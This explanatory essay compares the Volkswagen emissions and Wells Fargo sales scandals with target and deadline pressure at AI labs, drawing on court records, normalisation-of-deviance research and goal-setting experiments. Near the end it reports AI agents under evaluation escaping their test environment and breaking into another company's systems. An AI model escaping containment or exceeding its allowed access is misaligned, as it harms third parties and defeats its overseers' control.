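# Whether AI lab capability targets and launch deadlines recreate the pressure behind the Volkswagen and Wells Fargo scandals

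## The two scandals and how AI labs release models

Volkswagen, the German carmaker, and Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, each had a scandal in the mid-2010s in which employees faked results to meet demanding targets. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that got diesel cars through a pollution test they would otherwise have failed. Wells Fargo branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Both are now standard examples in the study of corporate misconduct.

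AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They also give their staff performance targets and release dates, and produce test results that customers, investors and governments rely on. How far the similarity extends depends on what happened at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo and on how labs release models.

### Volkswagen

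In 1998 the United States set stricter limits on car exhaust, known as Tier 2. Carmakers had to start meeting them in 2004 and comply fully by model year 2007. The limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) caused the trouble. Diesel engines produce large amounts of these gases, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs. For the Volkswagen cars researchers later tested, the limit was 0.07 grams per mile, and they had to meet it for 120,000 miles.

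Most of the public record of what followed comes from the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, in which Volkswagen accepted a statement of facts as true. By 2006 its engineers were designing a new 2.0-litre diesel engine for a project called US'07. Selling diesels in America was an important strategic goal for the company. The supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that both met the new emissions limit and attracted enough buyers, so they had their staff write software to cheat the test.

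The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, and the California Air Resources Board, its state counterpart, measured emissions in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers, called a dynamometer, while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. Because the sequence was fixed, software could recognise it. Volkswagen's software ran the emissions controls properly when it detected the sequence and otherwise switched to a second mode, in which NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

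A defeat device is software or hardware that makes a vehicle's emissions controls work in the official test but less, or not at all, on the road. American law allows some software that adjusts the controls, for instance to protect the engine from damage or to start it, but the manufacturer has to describe and justify each such function when it applies for the certificate it needs to sell the car. Volkswagen left its defeat device out of its applications.

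Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a different version of the software for a larger 3.0-litre engine. Those cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a mixture of urea and water, and the software injected less of it outside the test. A car that used less fluid could carry a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and could go longer between services.

The cars went on sale from model year 2009, and Volkswagen marketed them as "clean diesel". Around 2012, hardware in some of the 2.0-litre cars began to fail. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They refined the defeat device so that the car would start in road mode and the software would also check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. A senior supervisor approved the change in April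 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later into cars already on the road, through an update that employees described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

The discovery began outside both the company and the regulators. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the European limit for NOx. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesels sold in America would do, so it hired a team at West Virginia University. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), members of that team, recalled in a conference talk that they had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

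Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. They also drove one of the cars to Washington State and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third stayed at or below the standard except on hilly rural roads. Yet when the first two cars went through the official test at California's own laboratory, both were well under the limit. The report did not name the makes and warned against generalising from three vehicles. West Virginia University later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen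 vehicles* (2015).

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in about March 2014. For more than a year they gave the regulators false explanations, blaming driving patterns and technical faults, and offered fixes without mentioning the real cause. The regulators did more testing, asked increasingly specific questions and finally threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against instructions from his superiors in Germany, told Californian officials that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. The EPA made the matter public on 18 September, and four days later the company announced that the discrepancies affected about eleven million vehicles worldwide, a figure it repeated in *Key events*, part of its 2015 annual report. The company denied for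 a few more weeks that the 3.0-litre engines had illegal software, then admitted that they did.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars in the United States at about 590,000 (the plea agreement has 585,000). Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and it accepted an outside monitor for up to three years. Federal sentencing guidelines had pointed to a criminal fine of $17 billion to $34 billion. Prosecutors started from the bottom of that range, took off about a fifth for cooperation, and then subtracted $11 billion for money the company had already promised to car owners and to a fund for reducing pollution. Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) put the company's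 earlier civil settlement with car owners and environmental authorities at $15 billion. Volkswagen estimates the total cost at more than €30 billion (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*).

The criminal cases against individuals are ongoing. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison, with the longer term being four and a half years. The verdict is under appeal. A trial of six more former managers and employees opened there on 24 November 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, as the German press agency dpa reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*.

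### Wells Fargo

The Wells Fargo scandal grew over more than a decade out of a sales strategy that the bank was proud of, rather than from a single device invented at one moment. From 1998 the bank put more emphasis on sales volume, and above all on cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Someone with a current account might be sold a credit card, then a savings account, then online bill payment. The bank published the average number of products per household as its cross-sell metric and presented the metric's steady rise to investors as proof that the strategy worked. The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue, was responsible for the selling. Its leaders set sales goals for everyone from cashiers to regional executives.

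Wells Fargo admitted in its February 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice that staff had met sales goals through what people inside the bank called gaming. The practice dated from at least 2002 and became much more widespread over time. Staff forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' consent. They set up PINs for debit cards that customers had not requested so that they could register the customers for online banking, which earned further credit. A new account counted as a sale only once it held money, so they transferred the minimum from the customer's existing account or deposited their own money. Some changed the phone number or email address on file so that the customer would not hear about the new account, including through the bank's satisfaction surveys. Millions of customer records came to contain a Wells Fargo email address, a generic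 phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home.

Employees also talked customers into products they knew the customers did not need. This was often legal, which makes the scale of the scandal hard to state in one number.

The public first learned of the misconduct at Wells Fargo in October 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the bank had dismissed about 30 employees in the Los Angeles area for cheating on sales goals. In December the paper published a long investigation that drew on interviews with dozens of current and former staff. The Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. That year, the bank's Community Bank division gave federal examiners information that played down both the sales pressure and the extent of the misconduct.

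On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo settled with Los Angeles and two federal regulators for $185 million, a small sum for a company of its size. According to figures released with the settlement, staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without authorisation. A wider review in 2017, which went back to 2009, raised the estimate of potentially unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million. These estimates were based on patterns in account data, and nobody has an exact count. The Justice Department's agreement refers only to "millions" of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016.

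Between 2011 and 2016, Wells Fargo referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation over sales practices and dismissed over 5,300, nearly all of whom worked in branches. The chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned in October 2016, and the Community Bank dropped its product sales goals that year.

In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to end the federal criminal and civil investigations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, received $500 million of this to pass on to investors, according to the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*. The bank admitted to creating false records and to identity theft, but unlike Volkswagen it did not have to plead guilty. Prosecutors agreed to drop the matter if the bank kept to the terms for three years. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the Community Bank, pleaded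 guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve lifted its 2018 cap on the bank's growth.

### How an AI lab takes a model to release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer, a piece of software or a series of actions. Producing a new model usually takes months.

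Lab leaders start by planning how much computing power to use and what the model should be able to do. A capability target is a level of performance they want the model to reach, often a score on a benchmark, a place in a ranking or a goal with a date attached. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score and compare models, such as mathematics problems with known answers or faults in real programs that the model has to repair. Some rankings are instead based on votes by people who compare replies from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. Leaders may also set a launch deadline, a release date that staff are expected to meet, which may or may not be public.

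Training has two main phases. In pretraining, engineers use thousands of specialised chips to train the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Smaller trial runs let them forecast fairly well how good the finished model will be at prediction. Its score on a particular benchmark is much harder to forecast, so a capability target set at the start is partly a guess. In post-training, they turn the model into something people can use by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding replies that human raters or other models prefer, and rewarding correct solutions to tasks that a computer can check. Teams save versions along the way, run benchmarks on them and choose among them. The lab generally runs these benchmarks itself. It also chooses the settings, such as how many attempts the model gets, how long it may reason and whether it can use a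 search engine, which can change a score considerably.

The safety review is meant to establish whether the model may be released. Staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and how easily a determined person can get around its refusals. The lab's response to the results depends on its safety framework, its own written rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI the Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, a model with "High" capability in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them while it is still in development. A group of senior staff examines the evidence and makes a recommendation,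 and the company's leaders decide.

Many labs also have outside organisations test their models, usually with access that the lab grants. These third-party testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit that measures how long and difficult a task models can finish on their own. The testing window, the time that internal or outside testers have with a model before release, tends to fall late in the process because results from an early version may not hold for the final one. Outside testers may get the model with its safeguards on or off, may or may not see its written reasoning, and often need the lab's agreement on what they can publish.

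If the leaders approve the release, the lab puts the model into its apps and sells access to other companies, sometimes after a trial with selected customers. Some labs also publish the weights for anyone to download, which they cannot undo. A major release usually comes with a system card (some labs call it a model card), a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card can run to well over a hundred pages, and for most outsiders it is the main evidence of what the safety review found. By the time they can read it, the lab's own staff may have been using the model for weeks.

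Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models as they release them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful models for serious risks. Neither law requires a lab to obtain a certificate before releasing a model, whereas Volkswagen needed one before it could sell a car.

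## What made the pressure at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo lead to cheating

The pressure at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo was more specific than the demanding targets most companies set, which do not lead most staff to commit fraud. Dieselgate-style pressure, named after the press's term for the Volkswagen scandal, has five conditions. First, leaders set a target that staff cannot meet honestly with the time and means they have. Second, staff expect a penalty for saying so. Third, a shortcut can make the target look met. Fourth, the people who rely on the result have little chance of noticing the shortcut. Fifth, staff or their managers take the shortcut and hide it.

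The main evidence on Volkswagen is the statement of facts that the company accepted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department. The main evidence on Wells Fargo comes from two long documents. In the first, Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the bank's independent directors set out what their lawyers had learned from 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The report contains blunt criticism of the executives, but Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had largely passed over their own role. The second is the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* of January 2020, in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, accused five former executives. The notice presents only the OCC's side, but much of it rests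 on sworn testimony, and the OCC (2025) has since announced decisions against three of the five.

### Targets that nobody could meet honestly

A diesel car could meet the emissions limit Volkswagen faced, since one of the three that the West Virginia University team drove around California mostly did. Volkswagen's difficulty was meeting it with a car that enough Americans would buy. The 3.0-litre cars show this most clearly, because cheating allowed them a bigger boot and longer gaps between services. A company willing to give those up could perhaps have sold a diesel that met the limit, though to fewer people.

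Cost and the launch date presumably mattered too, but the statement of facts contains little about either. The first cars with the new engine came two model years after the limit took full effect, so it is hard to tell how much a shortage of time contributed. Technical problems during 2007 led to arguments about the project within the team responsible for emissions. At a contentious meeting on 5 October 2007, the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand let the project go ahead, knowing that the cars could pass the American tests only with the defeat device.

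Leaders at Wells Fargo often set sales goals that they knew many staff would miss. Wells Fargo's directors found that people in the bank called the annual plans "50/50 plans" because the planners expected only half of the regions to meet them. The Community Bank raised its goals every year from 2002 until 2013. In 2002, according to the OCC, a manager proposed a plan with 4% growth, and Carrie Tolstedt, then in charge of regional banking, told the manager to raise the growth figure to between 10% and 15%.

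The planners also started from the previous year's sales, including the fraudulent ones, so a fake account opened one year raised the number that the branch had to beat the next. Regional leaders complained that the baseline was full of "junk" accounts and that staff had to open still more of them to show growth. The bank lowered its goals somewhat for 2013 and again for 2014, but the directors judged that staff still could not achieve them. The bank's former general counsel agreed in testimony to the OCC that people had been unable to meet the lowered goals "even with the cheating".

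### What happened to people who objected

Wells Fargo constantly tracked its branch staff's sales. Reports called Motivators ranked the bank's districts by sales every day and every month, and individual scorecards changed every day. In Los Angeles, district managers put on themed costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report a sales figure.

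The OCC found that Wells Fargo dismissed about 8,520 employees over their sales performance, including for missing their goals, from 2011 to the third quarter of 2016. Over roughly the same period, it dismissed far fewer, about 5,300, for cheating. One branch manager got a formal warning after her branch reached 98% of its goal in one quarter and 90% in the next. In 2009, an investigations manager at the bank wrote of staff who had been in trouble for reaching only 104% or 110% of their goals.

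The directors were more cautious and could not establish how many people had been fired for missing goals. Two witnesses told them that human resources had instructed managers around 2013 or 2014 to stop these firings. The OCC dates that guidance to October 2016, after the bank had dropped the goals. Whichever date is right, employees believed they could be fired for missing goals, and that belief was enough to put them under pressure.

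Many employees told the bank what was happening. One wrote to Tolstedt and the general counsel in 2012 that management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. Senior people also objected. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer, and Tolstedt told her to stop talking to the risk officer. When regional leaders protested that the goals were too high, the Community Bank's leaders generally assumed they were bargaining for easier ones.

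The evidence of a penalty at Volkswagen is much weaker. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a piece of Audi software was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning its only purpose was to beat the official test, and that they could not use it in that form. In the autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, with their supervisors' support. At a meeting in November he heard how the device worked, decided to continue, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Some employees objected again years later, when colleagues wanted to add the steering wheel check, but were overruled again.

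The statement of facts does not show that Volkswagen dismissed, demoted or threatened anyone for objecting. Engineers could object, but their objections did not change the target. This pressure is weaker than the threat Wells Fargo bankers faced, though it may be enough to lead to cheating. Engineers who have taken a problem to the head of their department and lost can go along with the decision, resign, or report their employer to the authorities. The last two require personal sacrifice even if nobody has made a threat.

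### Easy shortcuts and weak detection

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea of software with two modes from Audi, and the official test was public and fixed. The settlement that followed was meant to make such cheating easier to detect. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, it required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to uncover the cheating.

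Cheating at Wells Fargo took no skill, because the bank's computer system let employees open an account or order a card without evidence that the customer had agreed. The bank's investigators once set up a few accounts for fictitious customers to help the police with fraud cases. Within 24 hours, two employees had found the accounts and ordered debit cards for them, stating in the system that they had spoken to the customers.

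Until about 2012, the OCC says, Wells Fargo caught employees cheating only if a customer or colleague complained. The bank then began to look for simulated funding, in which an employee moves money into a new account to make it look used. About 30,000 employees a month showed warning signs of this. For a time, the bank referred only the most extreme 0.01% of them for investigation, an average of three people a month. Some of the 30,000 were presumably innocent, since an honest transfer can look suspicious, but three investigations a month could not have deterred many of the guilty. After the *Los Angeles Times* articles in late 2013, the bank stopped this monitoring for about seven months because it was leading to too many dismissals.

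Wells Fargo's head of investigations testified that a boss would almost certainly know if an employee missed her sales goals, but that the employee was very unlikely to be caught for opening an unauthorised account. Cheating could therefore look safer to someone who needed the job.

### How the concealment grew

The cover-up at Volkswagen lasted much longer than the original decision to cheat. In July 2012 engineers used a document to explain the defeat device to two senior supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document. In April 2014, after the West Virginia results, employees briefed one of those supervisors on the fines the company might face per car. Supervisors then chose to look cooperative while hiding the software. When the company was about to confess, several employees took remarks by an in-house lawyer as advice to delete their files. About 40 people at Volkswagen and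 Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

At Wells Fargo, branch staff hid fake accounts from customers by changing the customers' contact details, and executives hid the extent of the problem from the board. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many Community Bank employees had been dismissed for improper sales. The presentation it received mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the total. The directors say they first learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements of September 2016. They thought Tolstedt and her risk officer had probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, without meaning to encourage fraud.

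### How the two cases differ

At Volkswagen, a small number of skilled engineers built a device, and supervisors who understood it approved it. At Wells Fargo, thousands of branch employees, many of them inexperienced, committed small frauds on their own, and nobody had to design anything or coordinate them. The OCC puts the number of employees involved in the hundreds of thousands over 14 years, but it extrapolated that figure from one type of misconduct. At least 30% of Community Bank staff left in every twelve-month period between 2011 and 2015, and employees who moved between branches brought their methods with them.

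Wells Fargo's senior managers rarely had to order the cheating. Lawyers for the directors read 1,341 files on employees who had left after an investigation, and only nine contained an accusation that a district manager, one level above the branch manager, had explicitly directed misconduct. The bank fired the employees it caught cheating but kept the sales goals, so it lost thousands of employees without solving the problem. At Volkswagen, a handful of supervisors could have ended the scheme in 2006 by refusing to approve it.

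The two groups also cheated to meet different kinds of targets. Volkswagen had to pass a legal test written by a regulator, while Wells Fargo staff were trying to meet sales goals set by the bank itself. Many of them broke the law and risked their jobs, but the fraud barely raised the cross-sell metric that the bank reported to investors. When consultants working for the directors removed unfunded and potentially unauthorised accounts from the metric for May 2011 to July 2015, it fell by no more than 0.04 in any quarter, from around six products per household. They did not remove accounts that customers had accepted but did not need, and the OCC maintains that misconduct inflated the metric and helped the share price.

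### Hard goals and private gain

If a hard goal is feasible, some people will reach it honestly, and if the penalties for missing it are mild, the others can admit that they fell short. It is difficult to tell from the results alone whether a goal is feasible, because people who cheat can report the same results as people who met the goal honestly. Wells Fargo's Arizona region went from last place to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years of getting a new leader. Tolstedt presented her as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. Arizona later turned out to be one of the two main centres of simulated funding.

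A better sign is whether the quality of the work falls as the goal gets harder. The share of new Wells Fargo accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then passed 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased its goals. Allegations of improper selling rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. These figures do not isolate the effect of the goals, because the bank was also watching its staff more closely after 2013, and the newspaper stories that appeared just as allegations peaked may have prompted more people to report. The long decline in account quality before 2013 is harder to explain without the goals.

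Fraud for private gain is also different, because it can happen without a sales target. In early 2012 a Wells Fargo banker could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for thirteen. These were useful sums, but the employees in the directors' files mostly blamed the pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. The files were not a random sample, and people accused of fraud have an obvious reason to say they were under pressure. But in 2004, nearly all the employees caught by the bank's own investigators had also said they cheated to keep their jobs. The investigators recommended that the bank stop threatening to dismiss people who missed their goals.

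The distinction is imperfect because keeping one's salary is also a private gain, and the executives the OCC charged earned more as sales rose. For Volkswagen, the statement of facts says only that employees acted at least partly for the company's benefit. For the comparison, it matters whether the cheating depended on the target, and most of the cheating in the Wells Fargo branches seems to have.

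### Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some organisations under pressure do dangerous things without anyone cheating. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safety norms because no disaster has followed yet.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for a delay. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

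As at Volkswagen, the Challenger engineers raised an objection, and their superiors went ahead to keep to a schedule. But *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) follows Vaughan in stressing that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights and had documented it openly. Each time the shuttle came back, the damage looked more acceptable. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and eventually the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to wait, when it should have been on the people who wanted to fly.

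Volkswagen's supervisors knew that their cars broke the emissions limit, so better information about emissions would not have changed their minds. Better information might have saved Challenger by correcting false beliefs about the danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people across NASA and its contractors knew about the danger, and blames the organisation for failing to put that knowledge together.

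Wells Fargo's leaders fall somewhere in between. They knew that staff were cheating, but many persuaded themselves that the problem was minor. In 2013 they learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of Community Bank staff each year for improper sales, and took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly. The executive responsible for the sales goals found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. But it covered only the people the bank had caught, and because it was an annual rate, the total number dismissed kept growing.

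The Boeing 737 MAX is harder to classify. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing modified its existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It hoped to certify the result as a variant of the old plane so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. During development, engineers gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data, which led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

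Barkett and colleagues treat Boeing's handling of MCAS as normalisation of deviance. Each change to the system was assessed as acceptable, and Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. The account by Kroll and colleagues is closer to what happened at Volkswagen. In their account, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. The company argued to regulators that a similar system already worked in a military tanker, but pilots were not told about important differences in the new version.

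Both accounts may be right about different people. An engineer could honestly approve one small change while a colleague knew that a full explanation would threaten the training exemption. The 737 MAX program had a demanding commercial target, a shortcut and weak oversight. Whether anyone also deliberately concealed information depends on what each person knew when they left something out, which can't be determined from a list of the design decisions.

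### Normalisation of deviance at AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms make AI labs prone to the same drift. The first is production pressure. Competition between labs, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a cause of delay, so people who urge caution have to justify themselves. The second is false assurance from earlier success. When labs release a model without a catastrophe, they take this as evidence that both the model and its tests were sound. The third is structural secrecy, which arises without anyone intending to hide anything. Safety staff, product staff and leaders work in separate groups, so a warning may not reach the person who decides. The fourth is weak independent oversight, since labs write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean.

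If this is correct, a lab could honestly follow every step of its safety review and still release something dangerous. Looking for a deception like Volkswagen's defeat device would not reveal the problem, because nobody would have lied.

The paper offers little direct evidence that labs are drifting in this way, and it acknowledges that none of it is conclusive. It examines disasters that investigators had already documented thoroughly, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Researchers have left labs and complained about safety, and labs have revised their safety frameworks, but both facts also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The paper suggests that labs that are learning would revise their rules when they discover something new about safety, while drifting labs would loosen theirs after competitors make a move.

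Barkett and colleagues admit other weaknesses in the comparison. Engineers can measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in a model is a warning or normal. AI labs also talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They reply that awareness does not prevent drift if the organisation stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

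One example from Barkett and colleagues also shows why drift and Dieselgate-style pressure need separate evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems, in what is known as the Hugging Face incident. The incident may well be a sign that OpenAI had grown too confident in its precautions. But Barkett and colleagues know about it from a report that OpenAI itself published, so in this instance OpenAI did not behave like Volkswagen.

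### The argument from analogy

The claim that AI labs recreate the pressure behind the two scandals depends on all five conditions, and each needs its own evidence. A demanding launch deadline is weak evidence of that pressure if the lab readily postpones it. A benchmark that researchers could manipulate gives them an opportunity to cheat but doesn't prove that anyone did. The conditions must also occur at the same lab, so an infeasible target at one lab and weak detection at another would not support the claim.

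1. Leaders of AI labs set capability targets or launch deadlines that their staff cannot meet honestly with the time and means they have.
2. Staff who say so expect to pay for it, for instance with their job, their standing or their influence over the project.
3. Staff have a shortcut that makes a capability target look met, or a safety review look complete, when it is not.
4. The people who rely on the results, including customers, governments and third-party testers, are unlikely to notice the shortcut.
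5. Under these conditions, staff or their managers take the shortcut and conceal it, as they did at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo.

Therefore, capability targets and launch deadlines at AI labs recreate the pressure that led to those scandals.

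## What experiments show about targets, time pressure and dishonesty

Psychologists can measure on a small scale how targets alone affect dishonesty. They randomly give some people a target and others none, let everyone score their own work, and count the false reports. The records from Volkswagen and Wells Fargo cannot isolate the effect of targets in this way, because nobody can rerun either case without them.

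### The word game

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) describe an early experiment with 154 undergraduates. Students had one minute per round to make words out of seven letters, and they played two practice rounds and then seven that counted. The researchers asked 57 students to do their best, gave 44 a goal of nine words a round with no reward, and offered the other 53 the same goal with $2 for each round in which they met it. In a pilot with 70 other people, nine words had been about the 90th percentile, so most students would miss the goal in most rounds. The instructions nevertheless described it as "difficult, but realistic".

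The students then scored their own work using Scrabble dictionaries. They had at least 25 minutes, and the experimenters left the room. For each round, students ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words. Those in the paid group had received an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills at the start, and they kept whatever they said they had earned. The workbooks and answer sheets had no names on them and went into separate sealed boxes, so it looked as if nobody could compare the two. But a final round had used a different set of letters for each student, which let the researchers match each answer sheet to its workbook without identifying the student.

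| Instruction | Students who overstated at least once | Average share of missed rounds overstated | Rounds overstated after exactly eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 3% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal of nine words, no reward | 22.7% | 8% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, $2 a round | 30.2% | 13% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Students with the paid goal had about 3.7 times the odds of overstating at least once as students with no goal, and those with the unpaid goal had about 2.5 times the odds. The average share of missed rounds that students overstated differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between the two goal groups combined and the group with no goal, which is usually considered a small to medium effect.

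The result for the unpaid goal is weaker than it looks. The researchers used one-sided tests, which consider only a difference in the predicted direction, and the comparisons with the do-your-best group gave p = 0.041 and p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Both would have been above the threshold in a two-sided test. The result for the paid goal would be significant in either test. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals could easily be due to chance.

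Students were more likely to lie when they had only just missed the goal. Some overstated their results in certain rounds and admitted missing the goal in others. These students averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about, against 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a near miss is more painful to admit.

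Carelessness does not explain the pattern, because careless students should understate their scores about as often as they overstate them. Only the students with no goal did so. However, a student who talked herself into accepting a doubtful ninth word would look the same in the data as one who lied outright.

Most students were honest, even with money on offer. Only one student took a dollar they had not claimed to earn, although anyone could have emptied the envelope. Students were much more willing to misreport a score and collect the money for it than to take money outright.

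### The dispute over goal setting

These results challenged one of the best-supported ideas in management research, that specific, difficult goals work better than vague ones such as "do your best". Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, its leading advocates, had reviewed nearly 400 studies by 1990, the great majority of them about the benefits of such goals.

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that experts had been recommending goals with too little caution. It says that hard, specific goals predictably lead people to neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take bigger risks, learn less, help their colleagues less and sometimes cheat.

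In an experiment by Staw and Boettger, students corrected a paragraph that contained both grammatical mistakes and glaring errors of content. Students who were trying to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds of error than students with a specific goal to fix one kind. In another experiment, by Gilliland and Landis, people choosing stocks had difficult goals for both quantity and quality, and they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

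The other examples came from companies. Sears set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and went on sale in 1970. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, managers rushing to meet that date signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car, the Pinto, could catch fire in a collision.

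Locke and Latham (2009) objected strongly in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* Their opponents quote them as complaining of "largely anecdotes" and asking about the word game, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Locke and Latham also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

Locke and Latham have a point about the anecdotes. A list of scandals leaves out companies that set hard goals and had no scandal, and Sears and Ford may have had other reasons to cut corners. Locke and Latham also asked whether the finding was typical. In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues conceded that it was not, but replied that most goal-setting experiments give participants no opportunity to cheat. If that is right, the hundreds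 of favourable studies are no evidence that people with goals stay honest.

Ordóñez and colleagues had therefore shown that a target can cause false reporting and that the older research was poorly suited to detecting this. They had not shown how often it happens at work, or how much of the misconduct at Sears was due to the quota. The rejoinder accepts that laboratory experiments are a poor way to measure how strong an effect is in a real organisation.

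The two sides also disagreed about remedies. In an earlier article, Latham and Locke had recommended control systems, a chief executive who sets an ethical example, and firing anyone who cheats, however much revenue that person brings in. Wells Fargo's experience is evidence against relying on dismissals, but it hardly tested the full recommendation because the bank's controls were so poor.

### Pay, rankings and repeated goals

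Later experiments tried to find out which part of a target leads to cheating. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* examined pay structure by comparing a bonus for reaching a target with a fixed sum for each word and with a tournament. Participants made about the same number of correct words under all three schemes, but they over-claimed significantly more under the target bonus.

*Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised June 2026) separates the effect of a target from the effects of pay and comparison with other people. A target alone caused minimal cheating. Cheating increased substantially when Chao and Larkin raised the pay for performance or presented the goal as a comparison with others. This fits the word game, in which only the paid goal had a clear effect, and Wells Fargo, which had sales rankings and bonuses.

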